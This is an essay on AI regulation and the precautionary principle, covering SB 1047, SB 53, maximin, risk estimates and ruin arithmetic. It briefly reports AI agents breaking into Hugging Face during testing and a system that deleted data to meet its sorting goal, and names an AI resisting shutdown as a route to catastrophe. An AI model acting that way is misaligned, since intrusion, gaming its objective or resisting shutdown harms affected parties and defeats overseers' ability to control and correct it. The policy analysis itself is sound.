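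Howard reasons that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety would therefore have to keep the model itself from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service. The companies that held the full model would have far more power than everyone else. Others would try to steal it or train their own, which Howard thought cost about $100 million, so the technology would end up with the largest organizations and whoever managed to steal it.

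Howard writes that if AI progress stalls, such rules would be unnecessary but "we can live with it". His argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, so evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't refute it.

The argument has weaknesses. A law can require reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety, and such a law need not keep every model from the public. The cost of training also concentrates power even without licensing, as Howard acknowledges, so the question is how much a particular rule would add to that concentration. Giving everyone the full model also gives it to attackers. Defenders may still have the advantage in cybersecurity, where they can use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities, but they may not have it against biological attacks, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

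Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do nothing until someone uses them. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during testing. He could reply that testing counts as use, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, before release. He based his claim that "we have time" on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent, which looks far too low after three more years of progress.

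| | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Main cost of rules | Rules they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | No | Lives that AI would have saved | None named in the manifesto |
| Howard | Perhaps | A few organizations gain too much power | Disclosure, rules for high-risk uses, checks before AI controls sensitive infrastructure |
| Howell | Perhaps, but in ways that are hard to foresee | Wasted effort and slower learning | Rules for particular uses, insurance, remedies after harm |
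| Thierer | Perhaps | Another industry that never grows | Existing law, with precaution for extreme harms |

These positions don't combine easily. An AI system good enough to design many new medicines would probably also help someone design a pathogen, so people who expect the largest benefits have reason to expect large dangers too. If governments can't enforce limits on AI, the limits won't prevent much harm, but they also won't delay much work outside the companies that obey the law.

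### How the cost depends on the rule

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, separates mild rules from severe ones. They consider a rule more extraordinary if it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They rate voluntary testing before release as relatively mild, and licenses and limits on open-weight models (which anyone can download) as much more severe.

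Some critics of AI safety rules doubt that severe restrictions would achieve much, because rivals and open-weight developers catch up with the leading models within months. They prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power grids defend their computers. But they agree that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and that a few months can be useful. Their own proposals need Congress to pass laws and spend money, and they admit that Congress does both badly.

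Comparing the two-year pause in the earlier example with milder rules shows how much the kind of rule matters. Suppose again that AI would save a million lives a year, and that each rule delays this benefit for as long as it delays a new model. This time the danger is an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 10 million people.

| Rule | Delay | Lives lost to delay | Reduction in the chance of the pandemic needed to break even |
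|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and report incidents | None | None | Almost none |
| Audit before release | 1 week | About 19,000 | 0.2 percentage points |
| License | 3 months | 250,000 | 2.5 percentage points |
| Pause | 2 years | 2 million | 20 percentage points |

The example overstates the harm of delay, since people could keep using existing models while they waited for a new one. But the delays would add up if developers couldn't start on the next model until a regulator had approved the last. Supporters of a pause would also object that extinction is a worse danger than this pandemic and requires a different calculation. The real numbers may also be impossible to get. Kaivanto argues that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, have too many uses for anyone to credibly identify the losses from restricting or allowing one by mistake.

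How much a rule would help foreign rivals also depends on the rule. If American companies are six months ahead, a two-year pause in the United States alone would lose the lead, and a three-month wait for a license would halve it. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan would hardly affect it if they could leave out trade secrets.

### What California's SB 1047 required

The California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June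 analysis, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the main threshold.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm". This included mass casualties from weapons such as biological ones. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

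If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Opponents called this the precautionary principle. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The objection was to an early provision that let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. The committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed it. The final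 bill required "reasonable care", and no official had to approve a model before release. It was much closer to an audit requirement with penalties than to Hawaii's demand for proof of safety.

### What opponents said it would cost

OpenAI predicted in an August 2024 letter that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. The Chamber of Commerce expected high compliance costs, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, expected the bill to entrench the largest companies. The committee's summary of their arguments contains no dollar figure. The committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If developers did follow them, complying with the bill would have cost little, and its main effect would have been to make those procedures enforceable.

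Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi considered it a light-touch bill that exempted everyone below its spending thresholds. Those thresholds weaken the claim that the bill favored large companies. They also weaken Howell's worry that only companies with deep pockets can afford compliance, since no others had to comply. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports Andreessen's theory that regulation mostly serves "Bootleggers", businesses that profit from it. OpenAI, which should have been one of them under this theory, opposed the bill, although it wanted federal rules. The theory fits licensing better, since a license can keep new competitors out.

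The bill's effect on open models was a more serious problem. A company that released its model for download would have remained responsible for considering what other people might turn it into, unless they did enough fine-tuning to count as developers themselves. The committee doubted that this was possible. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 had learned from 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), whereas fine-tuning can start to change a model's behavior with about 200,000, or one part in 65 million. A cautious company might have decided not to release its model openly, which is close to what Howard feared.

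### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even outside high-risk settings. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation but did not estimate the cost.

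His objections were in tension, since a law that also covered smaller models would have cost more. He also wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. The veto therefore gave the bill's opponents a victory without endorsing the general case against precaution.

Some critics still denied that there was much to prevent. Newsom had a group of experts draft a report on frontier models, and the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) replied that none of the harms listed in the draft were really catastrophic. That became harder to believe once models were good enough at hacking to alarm the Trump administration.

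### What has happened since

In August 2025, while California was considering a narrower bill, OpenAI (2025) asked the state not to duplicate the European Union's code of practice for AI, which it intended to sign and which already contained similar requirements. This complaint was much milder than its warning about departing engineers. Newsom signed the narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, although he had earlier doubted that size was a good test.

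SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

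Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what SB 53 has cost companies, how long it has delayed any model, whether it has made anyone leave California, or how much it has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The law hasn't stopped frontier development, since Anthropic, based in San Francisco, released Fable 5 five months after it took effect. That model became unavailable later in June because of a federal export-control order, not a state safety law.

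This is weak evidence against the predictions about SB 1047, because SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, the annual audit and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The audits in Illinois will be a better test. Even then, so few companies train frontier models that economists will have trouble separating the effect of a law from everything else that happened to those companies. European privacy law, which Pethokoukis suggests reduced venture capital for smaller technology firms, is a poor guide to laws that cover only the largest AI developers, because it applies to almost every business that handles personal data.

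Missing figures matter less for a reporting law than for a license or a pause. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 million a year to comply with a reporting law, and a life is worth $10 million. The law then has to save ten lives a year on average to be worthwhile. It would do that by reducing the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by one in a million. Someone could therefore believe that safety rules reduce the risk only slightly and still support the reporting law.

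Opponents can reply that mild rules lead to severe ones. Thierer counted 820 AI bills pending in the United States when he was interviewed. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who call for strong government action to say whether they would also restrict open-weight models or require approval for every release. The record so far is mixed. California passed a weaker law than the one Newsom vetoed, but Illinois has since brought back the annual audit.

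## When the worst case should decide

Someone can reject precaution as a general rule and still think a few dangers are bad enough to justify it, which is roughly Sunstein's position. He argues that strict precaution forbids every option, but in a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he defended two narrower principles, one for catastrophic harm and one for irreversible harm. He has since examined when a government should base its decision on the worst case alone, with AI as one of his examples.

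### Why catastrophes might need their own principle

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that governments should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, even if nobody can say how likely it is. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes the probability of a catastrophe is unknown.

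There is some evidence that the American government neglects catastrophic risks. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI. The Supreme Court has also let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

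But neglect and delay are reasons to do cost-benefit analysis properly, and don't show that governments need a separate principle. Phillips-Robins draws this conclusion, rejecting the precautionary principle and asking agencies to quantify catastrophic risks and support their estimates with careful qualitative argument. A separate principle is useful mainly when probabilities are unavailable.

### Paying to keep an option open

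Sunstein's other principle applies when a harm may be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood. He borrows the idea from finance, where an investor may pay for the right to buy shares later. A government can similarly give up something today so that it can still prevent the harm once it knows more. It should give up no more than the option value of waiting.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall. The model would bring $1 billion of benefits in the first year and $9 billion after that. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case criminals will use it to do $50 billion of damage. A year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous.

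| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $10 billion | −$40 billion | $5 billion |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | $9 billion | 0 | $8.1 billion |

Testing the model first is worth $3.1 billion more than releasing it right away, because the government can still block it if the tests go badly. An official who compared only release and a permanent ban would overlook this option and approve the release.

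Waiting helps only if people learn something from it. If the tests revealed nothing, the government would allow the release a year late and gain $4 billion instead of $5 billion. The option value in this example is $4.1 billion, the difference between waiting with useful tests and waiting without them. The case for waiting also depends on the fact that nobody can recall the model. If it ran only on the company's computers and the company could withdraw it before much damage was done, the government could allow the release and learn from the results, as Wildavsky would recommend.

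A lost benefit can be irreversible too, if people die during the year of testing whom the model would have saved. Suppose the first-year benefit consists of lives saved, and the government values each life at $10 million. The option value of $4.1 billion then equals 410 lives. If immediate release would save more than 410 people that year, the government should release the model now, despite the danger.

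Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes, so the word needs a narrower meaning. It can mean the loss of flexibility, or the loss of something distinctive or even unique that nothing can replace. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses. A delay to medical progress is only partly irreversible, because the medicine eventually arrives, but too late for the patients who died waiting. This is a reason to give extinction much more weight than delay, but not to ignore the harm delay does.

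The example assumed a 10 percent chance of danger, but testing first is better at any chance above about 2.4 percent. Officials therefore don't need an exact figure, only some idea of whether the chance is above or below that level. Sunstein points out in his 2024 paper that when a lack of information makes delay attractive, it will usually also prevent an agency from calculating whether delay is worthwhile.

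### When nobody knows the odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein uses "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but can't say how probable they are. One of his examples is a draw from an urn of 250 balls, in which you win $1,000 for a blue ball and lose $1,000 for a green one but aren't told how many there are of each. He separates this from ignorance, in which people can't even name the outcomes. Howell's worry about AI harms that nobody can list is about ignorance, but human extinction is an outcome people have already named.

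Uncertainty often has limits. Officials might know only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. They may then be able to use break-even analysis, and he gives two examples. In one, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so the government should adopt it. In the other, a new technology, perhaps a use of AI, has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, so banning it would be a mistake.

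These are easy cases, because even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein accepts that the method fails in harder ones. A technology might have benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, none with a known probability. Or its costs and benefits might each range from zero to $900 billion, or much more, with human extinction among the possible costs. Frontier AI looks much more like these cases than like the cybersecurity rule.

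One traditional approach is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary. With AI, the resulting chance of catastrophe depends only on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance is one in two. If they are "catastrophe from misuse", "catastrophe from loss of control" and "no catastrophe", it is two in three.

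People also tend to assume that the future will resemble the past. The economist John Maynard Keynes described this habit in 1937 and thought it was liable to collapse when people know very little about the future. Sunstein suggests that people might reason this way about AI, concluding that it won't produce horrific harm because earlier innovations didn't. Thierer's argument from the internet has the same weakness.

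### Gardiner's three conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without considering probabilities. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin you should choose B, and most people would. But if you knew that A almost always paid the $100 and B almost always led to the slap, A might be the better choice.

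The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin in an argument about justice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. He didn't think it was a good rule in general, and he described three features of a situation that make it plausible. In 2006 Gardiner turned these into a limited version of the precautionary principle. Governments should act to avoid the worst case if:

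1. nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes
2. the people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees
3. the other options have outcomes that people could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat has to be credible. Otherwise, anyone could stop a project by describing a disaster, and Wildavsky and Weiner worried that there is no limit to the disasters people can imagine.

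Phillips-Robins objects that a threshold of credibility reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01 percent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not. Officials need probabilities to set the right threshold for each danger, and if they have them, they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein notices the same puzzle and suggests that people may sometimes know that a likelihood is trivial without knowing much else. That seems right, since someone can be confident that aliens won't invade next year and still have no idea whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent.

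Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions, and the social theorist Jon Elster had made a similar argument against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein says the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. The reactor closures in Japan and Germany suggest one reason, which is that people had much more to lose by giving up nuclear power than its opponents assumed. That mistake was about the second condition, so the conditions themselves may be sound, but people can easily be wrong about whether a case meets them.

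### Objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections. The first, which he thinks is the weakest, is that Gardiner's principle is trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for $1, of course they should pay it. In most real disputes the precaution is expensive, so the second condition isn't met and the principle doesn't apply. Following maximin on climate change, for example, would mean spending a great deal immediately, and higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment.

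Many economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. In one example, option A offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome, while option B offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing B, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example gives the probabilities, while the case for maximin concerns situations where nobody knows them. Phillips-Robins imagines a regulator using maximin to reject a useful heart drug because of a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious problem. The same reply works here, because that regulator knows the probability and should use it. The objection is stronger under bounded uncertainty, because officials who know that a chance is below 0.05 percent may reasonably accept it without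 knowing the exact figure.

Other economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every event, since their choices imply one. Phillips-Robins applies this to governments, which have to choose a policy, even if it is to do nothing. If they choose badly, society will be worse off whether or not anyone estimated the probabilities. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strange noises also imply probabilities, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

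Both sides have a point. A government that allows a technology is acting as though the danger is small enough to accept, and stating that assumption explicitly helps others challenge it. But calculating the risk estimate that a decision implies provides no evidence that the estimate is right.

The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually find a probability or at least a range, such as 2 to 30 percent for a catastrophe from a pandemic or climate change. He accepts this but thinks that exceptional cases exist and that we face some of them now.

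### What avoiding the worst case gives up

Sunstein settles on a looser test than Gardiner's principle. He thinks officials should ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly, even without probabilities.

Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin you should take the first, because its worst outcome is less bad. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. In another of Sunstein's examples, the effect of allowing a new technology could range from a net loss of $10 million to net benefits of $2 billion a year. A regulator using maximin would ban the technology to avoid the possible loss, and would probably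 be making a mistake.

In cases like this one, Sunstein thinks there may be a good argument for maximax, the rule of picking the option with the best possible outcome. It makes sense when the options have about equally bad worst cases and one of them has a far better best case. For example, if a country believed that a catastrophe was just as possible with or without its own AI industry, because other countries would build the same systems, it would have a reason to develop AI for the larger benefits.

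Sunstein also imagines a society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and another 1,000 hazards that are bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. Removing any of them is expensive. A society that followed maximin might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for hazards that were almost certain. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of a possible catastrophe is enough to justify precaution, but it has less force if only a few dangers are both credible and catastrophic.

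He concludes that maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and the cautious choice doesn't involve very large losses. In the hardest cases, he says, decision theory can't supply an answer and officials have to use their judgment. But when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, as he believes is the case with AI, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

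That sentence is surprising from someone who has spent much of his career counting the harms of precautions, and it is hard to reconcile with his warning about lost benefits in the same paper. On the most charitable reading, he means it only for cases where he has already established, through his two questions, that the worst case is far worse and can be avoided without giving up too much.

### Applying the conditions to AI

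Gardiner's third condition is the easiest to meet, because hardly anyone would accept human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The condition about probabilities is plausibly met too, at least for extinction. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. Tests of what a model can do provide some evidence about the risk of misuse, though.

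People disagree most about the second condition. Andreessen and More expect AI to save enormous numbers of lives, so they care a great deal about the gains. Sunstein largely agrees with them on this point, writing that if we eliminate the worst cases associated with AI, we will also lose "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Gardiner could argue that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions, but it would be much harder to make the same argument about giving up advanced AI for good.

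But few proposals would give it up for good, and the condition has to be applied to specific policies. A permanent global ban clearly fails if the optimists are even roughly right about the benefits. A law requiring companies to publish safety plans and report incidents clearly meets the condition, because it gives up almost nothing. A licensing rule that delays each model by three months is somewhere in between.

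A two-year pause is harder to classify. Elster's version of the argument requires the options to have the same best outcome. As Yudkowsky's answer to More suggests, a pause nearly meets this requirement for humanity over the long run, but not for people who would die during the delay. So whether a pause meets the second condition depends partly on how much weight people give to those alive now compared with future generations, and Gardiner's conditions don't help determine that weight.

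Inexpensive policies most clearly meet the condition, which again raises the objection that Gardiner's principle is trivial. A government shouldn't need a theory of rational choice to justify an inexpensive reporting law. But people do oppose inexpensive rules on the grounds that the danger is too speculative, and the principle is a good answer to them if the threat is credible.

### Whether unreliable estimates are a reason to wait

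In July 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of extinction forecasts. They think a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

The usual way to estimate the probability of a risk is to look at similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, but extinction from AI has no close precedent. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and human control. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as feelings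 "dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 vary widely. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about it. The median AI expert put the chance at 3 percent, and the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

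Track records can't show whom to believe, because they reveal very little about how well someone judges rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

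The law professor Matthew Tokson replied in September, about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) argues that governments have long regulated dangers they couldn't measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson thinks governments should use maximin when a technology poses a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, and he calls AI a "prime example". He supported the bill as a small step in the right direction.

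Tokson also defends the estimates by arguing that each part of an extinction scenario has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess, Go and many tests. Some systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, such as one trained to sort data that found that deleting it was quickest. Since humans became dominant, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the probabilities.

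This is a reasonable way to organize the problem, but it doesn't remove much of the uncertainty. If people know only that each of three steps has a probability between 10 and 90 percent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent. The evidence is also much stronger for some steps than for others. The first is far easier to support now because AI has advanced so much since 2024, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents bear on the second. The fate of other species is still weak evidence about the third, because it shows what happens once a more capable species has taken over, not whether people would let AI do so.

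Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. He is probably referring to a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the share was between 38 and 51 percent depending on how the question was worded, so at most one wording produced a majority. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the people who chose to answer may not be typical. Tokson's two arguments also partly conflict, because more reliable estimates weaken the case for a rule designed for situations where no reliable estimates exist.

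But Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem. They say restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an event without precedent. One reader made this point in a comment on their essay, and asked whether governments shouldn't also choose policies that would help if the risk turned out to be high. The essay's answer seems to be that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates and their opponents don't. That may be the right burden of proof, but it doesn't follow from the estimates being unreliable. If the estimates are as poor as Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody can use them to show that the danger is small either.

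Tokson is not quite fair to his opponents when he presents them as wanting governments to ignore the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and they object mainly to restricting development. Their test is still too strict, because it would reject a smoke alarm, which is worth buying only if there is some chance of a fire. A better test would be whether a policy's benefits would outweigh its burdens across most of the range of risk estimates that informed people give. A ban on more capable models would be hard to defend to someone who accepts the lowest estimates, but a modest testing requirement would not be.

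Tokson's use of maximin has a further difficulty, which Phillips-Robins identified two years earlier in discussing pandemics. Most policies make a disaster less likely without ruling it out, so the worst case is the same under all of them. SB 1047 would have left extinction possible, if only because developers outside its reach could still cause it. Strict maximin therefore gives no reason to prefer the bill to no law at all. When Tokson says that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", he is comparing how likely the catastrophe is with the law and without it. That comparison requires probabilities, though they could be very rough if the bill would have cost as little as California's legislative committee believed.

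## Harms that end the trials

Wildavsky's case for learning from mistakes assumes that people survive them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warning about trial and error Thierer tried to answer, thought this assumption fails for some dangers. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss. Genocide is local but terminal, because it can annihilate a people. He used the term "existential risk" only for dangers that are both global and terminal, which would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

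Bostrom pointed out that people formed their attitudes to risk by trial and error. Earthquakes, epidemics and wars have happened many times, and survivors could prepare better for the next one. Nobody can learn from extinction this way, so people have to act beforehand on their best estimate of the danger. His first example of a man-made existential risk is the Trinity test. Scientists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to make decisions using the probability they can reasonably assign at the time.

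### The arithmetic of ruin

Suppose each trial of a technology has a probability *p* of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − *p*. A society must survive each trial to reach the next, so its chance of surviving *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so a society that takes this small risk 100 times will probably be ruined.

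| Chance of ruin per trial | Survive 10 trials | Survive 100 trials | Survive 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) build a version of the principle on this result in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Like the strong form, their version would put the burden of proof on innovators and require "scientific near-certainty" of safety, but only for harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. For everything else, they would weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. That includes small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident stays local.

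This is a good answer to the charge that precaution forbids everything. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't kill everyone else, and other people may learn from her mistake. Taleb and colleagues agree with Wildavsky that progress comes from tinkering in which mistakes do limited harm. They disagree with him about what a good record proves when the harm has no limit, since surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

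The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that people learn nothing about the risk from surviving a trial. Neither was true of the atomic tests. Suppose a physicist in 1945 had thought there was a 1 percent chance that atomic explosions could ignite the atmosphere. The total risk over a hundred tests would have stayed near 1 percent, rather than rising to the formula's 63 percent, because either the atmosphere could burn or it couldn't, and the first test largely settled the matter. Ruin also stops being inevitable if people reduce the risk fast enough from one trial to the next. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every time, the total stays below 2 percent however many trials there are.

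For AI, *p* could fall as developers learn from one model how to make the next one safer, provided that the early failures are small. But each new model is also more capable, which could raise *p*.

### Whether any chance of ruin is too much

Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm of ruin as infinite, because ruin is permanent. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

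If extinction counts as an infinite loss, refusing a technology also has an infinite expected loss, because a society that refuses it still faces some chance of extinction, perhaps from an engineered pathogen. Comparing expected losses then can't show which option is better, and Sunstein's paralysis returns. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. That record is evidence about natural risks, but not about nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which have existed for less than a century. Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss avoids the problem, but then the size of *p* matters again.

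Anyone who uses the ruin argument needs some basis for a *p*, the chance of ruin in each trial, that is above zero. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 99.99999 percent. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid estimating *p*. They say their method "relies on probability theory without computing probabilities", since it depends only on whether global harm is possible.

Their main example shows why this isn't enough. They argued that genetically modified crops fall squarely under their principle, because the genes can spread to wild plants and nearly everyone eats products made from the crops. Farmers have kept planting these crops in the 12 years since, and no ruin has followed. They could fairly answer that this proves little, because even a 1 percent chance of ruin each year would leave an 89 percent chance of getting through 12 years. But their argument had a bigger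 weakness from the start, which was that they showed how widely the crops spread without showing how that could cause ruin. A gene can spread everywhere and do little harm, and if one crop failed, farmers could plant others. People who worry about AI have described specific routes to catastrophe, such as a system that helps someone make a pathogen or one that resists being shut down, though experts disagree about how likely these are.

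James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, thinks arguments about AI and extinction often amount to "Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. However unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel says advocates of AI regulation can similarly justify any cost by pointing to a remote chance of extinction. He wants them to show empirically that the problem exists and that their solution would work.

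The objection is right about the version of the ruin argument that treats ruin as infinitely bad, which would let a one-in-a-trillion danger override everything else. It is much weaker against the estimates that people actually give for AI. Even at the skilled forecasters' median of 0.38 percent, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is about 30 million. A government can doubt the estimate, or doubt that a particular law would lower the risk, but the objection doesn't justify dismissing a danger of that size.

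Broughel also accepts stringent rules for dangers that are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible", and gives the example of AI that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He still wants resilience to be the default, partly because he finds it clearly better in four of eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and prevention clearly better in none. But in those four scenarios AGI is impossible, or it is harmless, or nobody can achieve the desired outcome. He leaves the choice between prevention and resilience open in the other four, where there is a danger and people can do something about it, so his list gives little support to a default of resilience in those cases.

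Steve Fuller, who developed his own version of the proactionary principle, doubts that *p* is above zero. In an article for IEET, he argues that people aren't powerful enough to build something that could annihilate humanity, and that they are strong enough to recover from their errors. This may be true of every technology so far, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that it is true of AI more capable than people.

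### The dangers that refusal leaves in place

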